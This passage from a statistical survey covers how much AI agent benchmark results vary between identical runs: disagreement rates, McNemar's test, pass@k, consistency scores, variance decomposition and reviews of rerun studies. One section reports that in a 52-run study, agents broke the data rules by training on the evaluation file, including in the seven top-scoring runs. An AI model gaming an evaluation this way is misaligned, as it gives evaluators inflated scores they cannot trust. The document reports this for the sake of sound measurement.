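| Compact + ReFold | 64k | 37 | 39 | 2 | 4 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Base | 256k | 37 | 39 | 3 | 5 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| ReFold | 256k | 39 | 37 | 5 | 3 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 2.8 | 4.0 |

The base configuration solved 37 of the 50 tasks in the first run and 39 in the second. 34 tasks passed both times, three passed only in the first run, five only in the second, and eight never passed. The total changed by only two, but the result changed on three plus five, or eight, tasks. Disagreement is therefore 8/50 = 0.16, and within-task variance is half that, 0.08. The standard deviation of a single run's score is √(0.08/50) = 0.04, or 4.0 points.

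If the 50 tasks were a random sample of the benchmark's 500, the same variance would give a full run a standard deviation of √(0.08/500), or about 1.3 points. With only eight flips, the 95% confidence interval for disagreement runs from about 8% to 29%, which puts that standard deviation between 0.9 and 1.7 points. Su and colleagues stratified their sample by repository and difficulty, but this should make little difference compared with a simple random sample if they drew from each group in proportion to its size. The estimate is close to the 1.0 to 1.8 points that Bjarnason and colleagues measured directly at temperature zero, with other models and ten full runs.

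The two columns of standard deviations show that estimates from two scores are unstable. They range from 1.4 to 11.3 points, while the estimates from task results range only from 3.2 to 6.0. Compact at 64k scored 38 and 37, which makes it look almost perfectly steady, but the result changed on one task in ten.

Comparing the base configuration with ReFold on a single run each would also have been misleading. ReFold led 39 to 37 in the first runs and trailed 37 to 39 in the second, so both average 38.

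Su and colleagues conclude that a difference of up to four tasks between two configurations is within the noise. That threshold is slightly too low if readers infer that a difference of five is real. If two equally good configurations each have a within-task variance of 0.08, the difference between their single runs has a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.16), or 2.8 tasks. A gap of five or more would occur by chance about one time in nine.

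### Testing for drift

Mask went from 17 solved tasks to 25, a much larger change than in any other pair. McNemar's test can help determine whether the agent's chance of success really changed between the runs. If it didn't, each flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. With b lost and g gained tasks, the exact two-sided p-value is

p = 2 × P(X ≤ the smaller of b and g)

where X is the number of heads in b + g tosses of a fair coin. For mask there are 18 tosses, and five or fewer heads come up in 12,616 of the 262,144 possible sequences, or 4.8%. Doubling this gives p ≈ 0.10, so a split at least this uneven would arise about one time in ten with no real change.

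The test ignores tasks that had the same result both times. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), for example, a new method fixed eight failures and caused one new failure across 20 problems, so the test uses only those nine. Wang describes the same calculation as a sign test and also gives an approximation, which is to divide g − b by √(g + b) and look up the result on a bell curve. For mask, the approximation gives p ≈ 0.06, but the exact version is safer with so few flips.

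The evidence for drift in mask is weaker than p ≈ 0.10 suggests, because mask was singled out as the most extreme of seven pairs. If none of the seven had drifted, the chance that at least one would have a p-value this low could still be as high as 50%. Su and colleagues suggest that mask was unstable because it ran closest to the context limit. In the run that solved 17 tasks, 26 of the 50 exceeded the limit, so a small difference in the length of an attempt could decide whether it finished. That would explain why so many tasks flipped, but not why most of them flipped in the same direction.

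*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses a one-sided version of the test because it checks only whether an optimised version of a model performs worse than the original. The one-sided p-value for mask would be 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. But a one-sided test is valid only if the evaluator chose the direction before seeing the results, and nobody had a reason to expect mask to improve on its second run.

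The test also has little power when there are few flips. With five flips, as for compact at 64k, even a 5–0 split gives a p-value of 0.06. With eight, only an 8–0 split gives a p-value below 0.05. A high p-value from such a small probe is therefore not evidence that nothing changed.

The test is more useful when the evaluator has a reason to suspect a change, for example after rerunning the same tasks a month later on a hosted model. If the model failed 20 tasks it had previously passed and passed five it had previously failed, p would be 0.004, and chance would be a poor explanation. The result wouldn't identify the cause, which could be a new model version, a different server or a changed website. It could also be a temporary problem during one run, which is another reason to do at least two runs on each date.

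McNemar's test can't measure repeatability because it tests only whether the overall chance of passing differs between runs, as *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026) explains in a review of agent evaluation. If an agent failed 25 tasks it had passed before and passed 25 it had failed before, the test would give p = 1, indicating no evidence of a change in the pass rate, even though the results changed on 50 tasks.

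The same review warns that a lost task isn't necessarily one the agent has become worse at. Even comparing three runs before an update with three runs after it doesn't solve this. If an agent passes a task half the time both before and after the update, it has a 34% chance of passing it fewer times in the later runs. The agent would then appear to have become worse at many tasks where its pass rate hadn't changed.

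### pass@k and pass^k from the counts

The probe's counts also give pass@k (at least one of k attempts succeeds) and pass^k (all k succeed). Bjarnason and colleagues use these formulas, written here for R runs:

pass@k = (1/N) Σᵢ [1 − C(R − cᵢ, k) / C(R, k)]

pass^k = (1/N) Σᵢ C(cᵢ, k) / C(R, k)

C(a, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from a, and it is zero when k is larger than a. The formulas cover every choice of k runs from the R available, so k can't exceed R. In the invented grid, task D passed twice in three runs. Of its three pairs of runs, one contains two passes and all three contain at least one pass, so task D adds 1/3 to the sum for pass^2 and 1 to the sum for pass@2. Over the five tasks, pass@2 is 73% and pass^2 is 47%.

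Raising each task's observed pass rate to the power k gives an estimate that is too high on average, for the same reason that the uncorrected variance is too low. For task D, it would give (2/3)² = 0.44 instead of 0.33.

The gap between pass@2 and pass^2 equals pairwise disagreement, because both measure how often exactly one of two attempts passes. For the base configuration in the ReFold table, 42 of the 50 tasks passed at least once and 34 passed twice, so pass@2 is 84%, pass^2 is 68%, and the gap is the same 16%. Since pass@1 is always halfway between the two, a reader can recover disagreement from a paper that reports only pass@1 and pass@2:

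d = 2 × (pass@2 − pass@1)

*SWE-agent* (2024), the paper on an early coding agent, reports six runs with GPT-4 on the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite. The scores ranged from 17.3% to 18.7%, with a standard deviation of about half a point. But pass@1 was 17.94% and pass@2 was 23.89%, so two runs disagreed on 11.9% of tasks on average, and within-task variance was about 0.06. That implies a standard deviation of 1.4 points, almost three times the observed one. If the tasks were independent, six scores would cluster this tightly only about 2% of the time. Luck still seems the most likely explanation, because problems that affect many tasks in the same run would normally make scores vary more.

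### Predicting the score of a rerun

A prediction interval gives the range in which a future score will probably fall. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, recommend reporting one with every benchmark score. If n runs have an average score x̄ and a standard deviation s, the interval for the average of n′ future runs is

x̄ ± t × s × √(1/n + 1/n′)

The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The term 1/n allows for error in the average so far, and 1/n′ allows for noise in the future runs. A confidence interval for the long-run average omits the 1/n′ term, so it is narrower. Setting n′ = 1 gives the interval for a single rerun. Blackwell and colleagues set n′ = n because they want to know what would happen if someone repeated the whole experiment.

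With three runs and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 95% prediction interval is ±7.5 points for a single rerun and ±5.3 points for the average of three reruns. The 95% confidence interval for the mean is ±3.7 points. These intervals are so wide mainly because t is 4.3 for three runs, compared with 1.96 for a very large number of runs.

With two runs, t rises to 12.7 and the formula becomes almost useless. For the base configuration in ReFold, it gives 76% ± 44 points, with an upper limit of 120%. The task results allow a more useful estimate. Replacing s with the 4.0 points calculated from the flips, and t with 1.96, gives ±9.6 points, or 34 to 42 solved tasks in a third run. This treats the 4.0 as exact, although it comes from only eight flips. The margin could be anywhere from about 7 to 13 points if we instead use the ends of the confidence interval for disagreement.

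Blackwell and colleagues suggest adding runs until the interval is narrow enough, for instance one percentage point wide. They tested six models on two sets of questions about compass directions, one with 100 questions and the other with 5,760. At temperature zero with a fixed seed, three runs were usually enough. Three runs are too few for agents. Bjarnason and colleagues found a median standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 coding tasks, and at that level an interval one point wide would take about 70 runs.

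Stopping as soon as the interval looks narrow is also risky when there are few runs. The three identical scores in the invented grid give an interval of zero width. Calculating the standard deviation from task results avoids this problem, because that standard deviation is zero only if no task flipped.

A prediction interval covers only reruns of the same tasks in the same set-up. Blackwell and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 Turbo on the smaller question set 90 times through Microsoft's service and 90 times through OpenAI's. The averages were 83.3% and 84.0%. The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.013), even though the model version appeared to be the same.

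### Comparing what the agent did

All the measures so far use only passes and fails. Comparing trajectories shows how much the agent's behaviour varied as well.

The simplest comparison finds the first point at which two trajectories differ. Bjarnason and colleagues define this as the position of the first token that differs, counting tool results as well as the model's output. Their definition assumes that the scaffold only adds to the context, so it would need adjusting for an agent like ReFold's compact configuration, which replaces old text with summaries. The measure is also very sensitive, because a harmless change of wording counts as much as a different command. It ignores everything after the first difference, including whether the runs returned to the same plan.

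Comparing tool calls excludes differences in wording. Yagubyan separately measures how similar the tool sequences are, how consistent the arguments are (such as the search phrase or file name), where the runs first diverge, and whether the final outputs agree. Separating the first two is useful because an agent can call the same tools in the same order but email the wrong person.

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, define consistency scores from 0 to 1 for an agent's outcomes, trajectories and use of resources. Outcome consistency is

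C = (1/N) Σᵢ (2p̂ᵢ − 1)²

With five runs, a task scores 1 if the results all agree, 0.36 if one differs from the rest, and 0.04 if they split three to two. Readers found a mistake in an early preprint's version of this calculation, so anyone reusing the formula should take it from the final version.

Outcome consistency contains the same information as disagreement. Since (2p̂ − 1)² equals 1 − 4p̂(1 − p̂), a reader can convert one into the other:

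d = ½ × (1 − C) × R/(R − 1)

The factor R/(R − 1) is needed because the Princeton score uses the uncorrected variance. A task that the agent passes half the time should score 0, but on average it scores 0.5 with two runs and 0.2 with five. Evaluators therefore shouldn't compare these scores across probes with different numbers of runs.

Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists 13 agents on 26 customer-service tasks, which were left after other researchers found errors in 24 of the original 50. Outcome consistency ranged from 0.31 to 0.77. With five runs per task, this means that two runs of the same task disagreed 43% of the time for the least consistent agent and 14% for the most consistent. The least consistent agent passed 65.4% of its attempts. If it had the same 65.4% chance of passing every task, two runs would be expected to disagree 45% of the time, so its result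 on any one task was almost as unpredictable as it could be at that pass rate.

Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA* covers 12 agents on a benchmark of web research and file handling. The agent with the lowest accuracy, 20%, has the highest outcome consistency, 0.72. An agent that nearly always fails will have consistent results. Outcome consistency is therefore only partly independent of accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of it. The formula gives a true score of 0.36 to an agent with a 20% chance of passing each task, and 0 to an agent with a 50% chance. Princeton's *Key Findings* reports that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggests that this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task. Some of that pattern could also come from small models failing more often.

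Two scores compare trajectories between runs. The first compares the share of each type of action in two runs, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the shares are identical. The second compares the order of the actions, using the Levenshtein distance (the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other) divided by the length of the longer sequence. Each score is 1 minus the average difference over all pairs of runs.

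Suppose one run searches, opens a file, edits it and runs a test, while another searches, edits, opens and tests. Both runs use the same mix of actions, so the score for the mix is 1. Changing one sequence into the other takes two substitutions among four actions, so the score for order is 0.5. Princeton's scores for real agents on GAIA are also lower for order (0.49 to 0.73) than for the mix of actions (0.66 to 0.83).

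Resource consistency measures how much cost, time and the number of calls vary between runs of the same task. The formula divides each resource's standard deviation by its mean, averages these ratios, and takes the exponential of minus the average. The GAIA scores of 0.54 to 0.69 imply that resource use typically varied by about 37% to 62% of its mean. The τ-bench scores of 0.77 to 0.85 imply about 16% to 26%.

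A low trajectory score isn't necessarily a fault. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that tries different approaches may cope better with unexpected obstacles, and they suggest leaving trajectory scores out of the overall rating when that flexibility is useful. Taking different routes to the same outcome is more of a problem for an agent that issues refunds or orders medicines, because someone may have to audit each step.

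## What published reruns on small task sets have found

Published reruns differ widely in how closely their results repeat. One memory system's score moved by less than a point over six runs, while a small clinical agent changed its orders between runs on every task where it placed any. The tasks and the set-up account for much of that difference, so a new rerun should be compared with studies that used similar tasks and set-ups.

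### Clinical orders that changed under the same verdict

Bellibatlu and colleagues compared both the orders an agent placed and its grades across repeated runs. They ran Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on 50 MedAgentBench tasks, five times at each of two temperatures (0.05 and 0.7), for 1,000 attempts in total. Both models were quantized to 4 bits and ran on one consumer GPU, which handled one request at a time. Each attempt could take up to eight turns.

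The researchers avoided temperature zero because single requests repeated exactly at that setting on their idle server. Under shared load, four of the 12 greedy combinations varied. Each model varied on only one prompt, whether or not the seed was fixed. Qwen varied on the question about a deteriorating patient, and Llama on the choice of treatment.

| | Qwen, 0.05 | Qwen, 0.7 | Llama, 0.05 | Llama, 0.7 |
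|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that passed | 31% | 30% | 22% | 18% |
| Tasks whose verdict flipped | 5 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 11 of 50 | 21 of 50 |
| Tasks with an order in at least one run | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Tasks whose orders differed between runs | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Tasks whose orders differed but whose verdict did not | 3 | 10 | 3 | 22 |
| Pairwise disagreement in orders, on tasks with an order | 8% | 29% | 33% | 78% |

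At temperature 0.7, Llama placed orders on 43 tasks, and the orders differed between runs on all 43. On 26 of these tasks, it placed an order in some runs but not in others, and when it placed none, it usually ended the attempt as if it had finished. The medical content changed on 28 tasks. In one task, it recorded the same blood pressure in different runs as "118/77" under the code for systolic pressure and as either 118 or 77 under the code for diastolic pressure.

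The agent failed 22 of the 43 tasks on all five runs. Across all four combinations of model and temperature, 38 tasks had different orders but a constant verdict. The agent failed 36 of these every time and passed the other two every time. In those two, the orders differed only in the label beside an identical procedure code. The study therefore shows agents failing in different ways, and Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that they would need stronger models to show the same variation in successful runs.

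Some of the differences would have mattered on a real system. When the researchers sent the same order to two addresses that the agents had used, the benchmark's record server created the order at one and rejected it at the other. During the benchmark, agents receive a success message for any order that the software can parse, so they had no reason to correct the address.

Both models' orders varied more at the higher temperature. Part of Llama's increase came from tasks on which it had placed no orders at temperature 0.05. But among the 20 tasks where it placed orders at both temperatures, ten became inconsistent at 0.7 and none became consistent. The 50 tasks come from five families, and when the researchers counted each family as one observation, five observations were too few for a significant result.

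Bellibatlu and colleagues say that their protocol carries over to other setups but the rates they measured do not. They tested two small, compressed models on one server, using the benchmark's original scaffold and the first ten tasks of each family. A newer scaffold removes the hand-written web requests that caused many of the failures, and a frontier model might show none of this variation.

### Reruns at temperature zero

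Papers that rerun a benchmark at temperature zero usually do so to defend a result they have already reported. In *MemCode*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a memory system six times on 1,540 questions about long conversations. The system used GPT-4o-mini, through a hosted service, to write memories and answer questions, and the same model judged the answers. The scores ranged from 77.86% to 78.70%, a gap of 0.84 points, or 13 questions, with a standard deviation of 0.35 points. If the questions are independent, this standard deviation implies a within-task variance of about 0.019, so two runs would disagree on roughly 4% of the questions.

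The reruns were meant to show that the published score of 78.12% was typical. It ranked fourth of the six scores. Li and colleagues attribute the variation to the hosted service, borderline cases in long prompts, and judgements on answers that were nearly right or nearly wrong.

The reruns also help interpret the paper's other comparisons. On the smallest category, with 96 questions, the six runs scored between 43.75% and 50%. The published run scored lowest, 6.25 points below a rival method based on keyword search, but identical runs differed by as much. The paper's tuning experiments are more convincing. Most of the 11 alternative settings scored less than a point below the published run, but all 11 scored below the worst of the six runs, which would be unlikely if the settings made no difference.

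The spread was larger in *EnvPilot* (2026), where an agent built on DeepSeek-V3-0324 set up software environments. The full version solved 84, 78 and 87 of 112 tasks in three trials, and a version without one component solved 72, 70 and 67. The standard deviations were 4.1 and 2.3 percentage points. If every task were a coin toss, the standard deviation would be 4.7 points, so 4.1 is surprisingly high. It may be due to chance, since three scores give only a rough estimate, or something may have affected whole trials. The paper mentions network delays as one possible cause. It describes the purpose of the repeated trials as ensuring "the robustness of our findings", and the main finding does hold up, since the full version solved more tasks in its worst trial than the other version did in its best.

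*MEME* (2026), another memory benchmark, reran only a subset of ten episodes, five times each, with hosted models. The reruns were meant to confirm that its single-run results were "not sampling artifacts" and to measure the noise against which to judge an attempt at improving the prompts. *MEME* calls this the noise floor, although it covers variation in the whole system, not just in identical single requests. Each memory system's overall accuracy had a standard deviation of at most two points, and the systems' ranking stayed the same. For one system, though, accuracy on one type of question averaged 26% with a standard deviation of nine points, so a subset large enough to check an overall ranking can still be too small to check results for individual question types.

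The SWE-bench reruns by Su and colleagues and by Bjarnason and colleagues are a better guide to long coding tasks than these three benchmarks, none of which closely resembles such a task.

### Reruns at other settings

Guan and colleagues reran 278 of their web-page tasks to measure variation between runs, testing four models twice each in two modes. GPT-5 mini, working from images of the page, scored 52.5% both times, but its result changed on 48 tasks (17.3%), of which 24 went from pass to fail and 24 from fail to pass. Even if the agent's chance of success stayed the same on every task, 48 changes would split evenly only about 11% of the time, so the identical scores were partly luck. The changes occurred mainly on medium and hard tasks and on those that involved dragging or sliders.

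An agent can also pass far fewer tasks on every run than on at least one. In *ORAgentBench*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro three times on 107 planning problems, such as routing vehicles and scheduling staff, with 45 minutes per problem. The agent passed 47 tasks at least once but only 14 every time, so its result changed between runs on 33 tasks, or 31%. On average, two runs disagreed on about 21% of tasks. Of the 34 hard tasks, the agent passed 11 at least once and only one every time.

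The stated purpose was to estimate how much runs of an identical configuration vary. But the researchers chose one of the three runs because it was closest to the profile in their main results. Choosing a typical run makes the spread look smaller than it would across three arbitrary runs.

Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, repeated an evaluation to learn how much of an improvement from reinforcement learning was real. Their OpenThoughts-Agent project trains open models for agentic work. They evaluated one checkpoint, a saved version of an 8-billion-parameter model, twice on every benchmark. They also trained two near-copies of it, which let them compare the noise from evaluation with the noise from training.

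The two evaluations differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most benchmarks and by about 11 points on FinanceAgent-Terminal, which has 50 tasks. Average scores on the main benchmarks differed by at most 1.6 points across the three training runs. Reinforcement learning improved scores by about five points, so training noise is unlikely to explain the improvement.

Raoof and colleagues attribute the 11-point gap to the small number of tasks, but this is probably not the whole explanation. They normally run each task three times, which gives 150 attempts on this benchmark. Even an agent with a 50% chance of passing each task would produce a gap of 11 points or more only about 6% of the time. A change in the tools, the server or the grader could also have contributed.

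### Variation in tool calls

Yagubyan's study measured how consistently agents use their tools over 1,140 attempts at 19 office tasks. It kept the usual default temperature of 1.0 to measure agents as people normally use them.

The average similarity between two runs was 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for the details in each call. The second measure is the share of all distinct details in two calls that appear in both. For example, if two calls schedule a meeting on the same date and for the same length of time but at different hours, they share two of four distinct details and score 0.5. The final written answers were identical less than 5% of the time, so an evaluator who compared only that text would conclude that the agents almost never repeated themselves.

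Vague requests reduced consistency. The similarity of details was 0.52 for requests such as "What should I focus on this week?" and 0.72 for clearer tasks. Consistency also varied by model. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.71 for the sequence of tools, while the other five models scored between 0.87 and 0.92. The study had only three or four tasks of each type, which is too few to rank the types precisely.

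### Fifty-two runs on one task

*Identical Runs, Different Results* repeated a single task many more times, running each of the six pairings of three scaffolds and two hosted models 52 times. Agents edited the training code of a program that predicts which US flights will leave late. The score was the chance that the finished program ranks a late flight above an on-time one, measured on flights the agents never saw. The starting code scored 0.7148.

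After excluding runs that broke the task's data rules, the average scores of the six pairings ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a spread of 0.0095. The typical standard deviation between runs of the same pairing was slightly larger, at 0.0107. Retraining a finished program reproduced its score to within about 0.0002, so almost all of the variation between runs came from differences in the code the agents wrote.

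Small comparisons were therefore unreliable. When the researchers compared the averages of three runs from each of two pairings on the same model, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. To estimate how many runs each pairing needs, they used the approximation

n = 16s²/g²

where s is the standard deviation between runs and g is the difference to detect. This gives an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For the widest gap between two scaffolds on the same model, 0.0053, it requires about 65 runs of each.

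Repeating the runs also revealed rare violations of the data rules, such as training on the evaluation file. These occurred in ten of the 312 runs, including the seven with the highest scores. An evaluator who ran the agent several times and kept the best result without checking the code would have been quite likely to choose a run that broke the rules.

### The figures side by side

In the table, "disagreement" means a difference between two runs' pass-or-fail results, and SD is the standard deviation of scores across runs. A dash marks an unknown setting.

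| Study | Tasks × runs | Temperature | Server | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bjarnason and colleagues | 500 × 10 | 0 | Own GPUs or hosted | SD 1.0 to 1.8 points |
| Su and colleagues | 50 × 2 | 0 | Own GPUs | Disagreement 10% to 36% |
| *EnvPilot* | 112 × 3 | 0 | – | SD 2.3 and 4.1 points |
| Li and colleagues, *MemCode* | 1,540 × 6 | 0 | Hosted | SD 0.35 points |
| *MEME* | 10 episodes × 5 | 0 | Hosted | SD up to 2 points |
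| Bellibatlu and colleagues | 50 × 5 | 0.05 | Own GPU | Flips on 10% and 22% of tasks |
| Bellibatlu and colleagues | 50 × 5 | 0.7 | Own GPU | Flips on 24% and 42% of tasks |
| Yagubyan | 19 × 10 | 1.0 | Hosted | Similarity 0.87 (tools), 0.69 (details) |
| Raoof and colleagues | 50 to 500 tasks, evaluated twice | Sampled | – | Gap 0.3 to 3.7 points, once about 11 |
| Li and colleagues, *ORAgentBench* | 107 × 3 | – | Hosted | Disagreement 21% |
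| Guan and colleagues | 278 × 2 | – | Hosted | Disagreement 17% (GPT-5 mini) |
| *AgentRewind* | 82 × 3 | – | Hosted | Disagreement 7% to 34% (GPT-5.4) |
| *Identical Runs, Different Results* | 1 × 52 | – | Hosted | SD 0.0107 on a scale from 0 to 1 |

### Why the figures differ

The spread of scores shrinks as tasks are added. The same within-task variance gives a standard deviation of 4.0 points on 50 tasks but only 0.7 on 1,540, so a small spread on a large benchmark is weak evidence that an agent is consistent. Disagreement is a fairer comparison because it doesn't shrink as tasks are added. The memory system in *MemCode* is still unusually steady by that measure, with roughly 4% disagreement.

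How often runs disagree depends mainly on how many tasks the agent has a middling chance of passing. *cua-speedrun* reports five runs of GPT-6 Astra on 50 OSWorld tasks, in which the agent got almost the same result on each task every time. The set-up can change how often runs agree, even when the model and tasks stay the same. *AgentRewind* tested GPT-5.4 on 82 tasks with several strategies for recovering from mistakes. With one strategy, all three runs agreed on 90.2% of the tasks, and with another, on only 48.8%.

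The choice of subset can have a similar effect. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, a Claude Sonnet agent's results varied on 25.3% of 87 tasks over five runs. In a separate set of runs on 50 of those tasks, with the same configuration, they varied on 46%. A random draw of 50 would have included about 13 such tasks rather than 23, so the smaller set alone would have made the agent seem almost twice as erratic.

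Longer attempts give runs more chances to diverge. This may help explain why the memory system, which answers each question in one reply, gave more consistent results than most of the agents. Task difficulty is a poor proxy for length in predicting whether results will repeat. In *ORAgentBench*, the agent's average pass rate fell from 40% on easy tasks to 14% on hard ones, but the share of tasks that flipped between passing and failing stayed at around 30%. Many hard tasks gave consistent results because the agent always failed them.

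Server load is harder to isolate because hosted services don't reveal it. *AgBench* (2026) ran 60 tasks three times in each of eight configurations on a local GPU, at two levels of load, a design that could help isolate the effect. The broad differences between configurations persisted across the repeats, but *AgBench* warns that small differences should be read alongside the variation between runs. Bellibatlu and colleagues changed the load only for single requests, so they can't estimate how much a busy server would have changed their agents' orders.

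### Comparisons the designs can't support

The table can't show whether temperature zero makes agents more consistent, because the studies at zero used different tasks and models from the others. Bjarnason and colleagues ran the same agents on the same tasks at temperature zero and above it, and found no reduction in spread at zero. Yagubyan did not run agents at temperature zero, and Bellibatlu and colleagues compared two temperatures above zero.

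Rankings of models by consistency need similar caution. In the clinical study, Llama's orders varied more than Qwen's, but the two models placed orders on different sets of tasks, and the researchers did not test the difference. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, results varied on 18% of the 50 tasks for one model and 46% for another. The mix of previously passed and previously failed tasks differed between the models, so the paper treats their rates as comparable only within each of those two groups of tasks.

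The one-task study measures a continuous score, so it has no flip rate, and its estimate of 65 runs applies only to that task and that gap. Most of the models in the table are well behind the best available in late 2026, so the rates may not apply to newer models.

The work by Su and colleagues, which found disagreement on 10% to 36% of tasks, is the closest match for a new probe of a coding agent on about 50 tasks. Disagreement of 2% would be unusually low and would be a reason to check for a response cache or a shared seed. Independent runs with the same chance of success disagree on at most half the tasks on average, so a figure well above 50% would suggest that something changed between the runs.

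## Why the spread between runs is not the uncertainty about a model's performance

An agent whose results never vary has no spread between runs, but its score is still uncertain as an estimate for similar tasks. If it passes 40 of 50 tasks drawn at random from a larger pool, the usual formula for the standard error of a proportion gives

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.057

or 5.7 points, which makes the 95% confidence interval roughly 69% to 91%.

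Wang gives a similar example with two models. One answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly, the other answers 52, and neither ever changes an answer. Every rerun would show the same two-point lead. But the number of questions each model answers correctly in a fresh set of 100 has a standard deviation of about 5, so a different set could easily reverse the order.

### The two parts of a score's variance

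Suppose the agent has a chance pᵢ of passing task i. Across the pool, these chances have an average μ and a variance B, the between-task variance. If the agent attempts task i in R runs, its observed pass rate varies around pᵢ with a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/R. The average of this over the pool is V/R, where V is the within-task variance. The observed pass rate on a randomly drawn task therefore has a variance of B + V/R, and the average over N independently drawn tasks has a variance of

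Var(score) = (B + V/R) / N

More runs reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both. For the agent whose results never vary between runs, B is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and V is zero, so more runs don't reduce the uncertainty.

B doesn't contribute to the spread between runs because every run uses the same tasks. If the sample happens to be easy, every run's score is too high by the same amount. The common calculations therefore estimate different things:

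| Calculation | Variance it estimates |
|---|---|
| Spread between single-run scores | V/N |
| Error of an R-run average on the same tasks | V/(NR) |
| Usual formula for a proportion, from one run | (B + V)/N |
| Variance of the tasks' pass rates over R runs, divided by N | (B + V/R)/N |

The third row works because B + V always equals μ(1 − μ) when tasks are pass-or-fail. One run is therefore enough to estimate the performance uncertainty from sampling tasks and attempts, but not how much of it comes from each. With two or more runs, an evaluator can calculate V from the flips. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) estimates B by subtracting V/R, the run-to-run noise left in the observed pass rates, from the variance of those rates.

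### Five runs of GPT-6 Astra

*cua-speedrun* reports GPT-6 Astra's five runs on 50 OSWorld tasks in enough detail to calculate both terms for a leading agent. At low reasoning effort, it fully completed 42 tasks in every run, another two in four of the five runs, and the other six in none, so its average score was (42 + 2 × 0.8)/50 = 87.2%.

Only the two tasks whose results changed between runs contribute to V, which is 0.008. The standard deviation of a single run's score is then √(0.008/50), or about 1.3 points. The five observed scores had a slightly larger standard deviation of 1.8 points because both tasks failed in the first run, which scored 84% while the others scored 88%.

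The pass rates of the 50 tasks have a variance of 0.107. Subtracting the run-to-run noise, V/R = 0.0016, leaves a B of about 0.106, so the standard error from the choice of tasks is √(0.106/50), or 4.6 points. Including the run-to-run noise barely changes this, and the 95% interval for the model's pass rate on similar tasks is about 78% to 96%. The standard error after a single run would have been about 4.8 points, so the other four runs added very little precision.

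The same agent also did five runs with a faster connection to the desktop, which returned screenshots within milliseconds. This time 40 tasks passed in every run, four passed in four runs, one passed once and five never passed. Results varied more between runs, with the standard deviation rising to 2.0 points, but the success rate was no less certain, as the standard error for similar tasks fell slightly to 4.5 points.

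These runs used different seeds and did not test temperature zero, which GPT-6 Astra doesn't support. The calculation also treats the 50 tasks as a random sample, although the researchers chose them to represent the full benchmark.

The two errors can be closer in size when more of an agent's tasks are borderline. For the base configuration that Su and colleagues ran twice on 50 SWE-bench tasks, V was 0.08 and B works out to about 0.105. The run-to-run standard deviation was 4.0 points, and the error from the choice of tasks was 4.6 points.

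### What more runs can gain

Zhou and colleagues measured both terms for 16 models on 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode. Each model attempted each problem five times with each of two prompts, at a temperature of 0.3 where the provider allowed it. Each attempt consisted of writing one program, so the models were not acting as agents.

Five runs of 99 problems give 495 results, but these results are not independent. Putting them all into the formula for a proportion, which assumes independence, typically gave an interval 2.05 times too narrow for estimating performance on new problems, because five attempts at one problem give less information about a model than single attempts at five problems. The same interval was 1.96 times too wide for the fixed set of 99, because the formula counted lasting differences in difficulty between problems as random noise. When Zhou and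 colleagues used intervals suited to new problems, they couldn't separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on their leaderboard.

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) ran a small coding agent four times on each of 128 tasks, and the agent passed 19.5% of the 512 attempts. The pooled formula gives a standard error of 1.75 points. This is again too large for the average on those 128 tasks, for which the paper calculates 1.01 points using only the variation within tasks. It is also too small for new tasks of the same kind, for which the same figures imply about 3.0 points.

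Even with infinitely many runs, a variance of B/N would remain. Compared with a single run, repetition can therefore divide the variance by at most

1 + V/B

The median value for Zhou and colleagues' models was 1.34, which means that unlimited repetition would narrow the median model's confidence interval by only 14%. The largest reduction for any model would be 23%. The reductions are small because, on average, about 80% of the problems gave the same result in all five attempts. The maximum reduction depends on the temperature and the tasks, so it doesn't transfer to other benchmarks. It is about 4% for GPT-6 Astra's standard OSWorld runs and 25% for the base configuration in Su and colleagues' experiment.

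An evaluator estimating performance with a fixed number of attempts should therefore use as many tasks as possible before repeating any. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues) gives an example with 400 attempts and a between-task variance five times the within-task variance. In that example, running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each. Repeats are still necessary for measuring V, and Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs gave a usable estimate of how the variance divides.

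The uncertainty about an agent's performance can be much larger than the spread between its runs. In *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a Claude Sonnet 5.5 agent designed optical components for 26 engineering tasks, three times each, and each design was scored from 0 to 1. The agent's average score was 0.316, and the three run averages had a standard deviation of 0.011. With the tasks held fixed, the 95% interval for the average was 0.305 to 0.326. When the researchers also resampled the tasks, the interval was 0.230 to 0.400, about eight times as wide.

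### Intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) expresses the balance between the two variances as one number:

ICC = B / (B + V)

The coefficient is 1 if each task always gives the same result and some tasks pass while others fail. It is 0 if the agent has the same chance of passing every task. It was 0.93 for the agent in *PhysDesignBench*, and Zhou and colleagues found values from 0.59 to 0.95.

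Mustahsan and colleagues calculated it for models with search tools, mostly from 64 attempts at each question. On FRAMES, a benchmark of questions that require combining several documents, values ranged from 0.50 to 0.71. On GAIA, they depended on the model and the difficulty level:

| GAIA level | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
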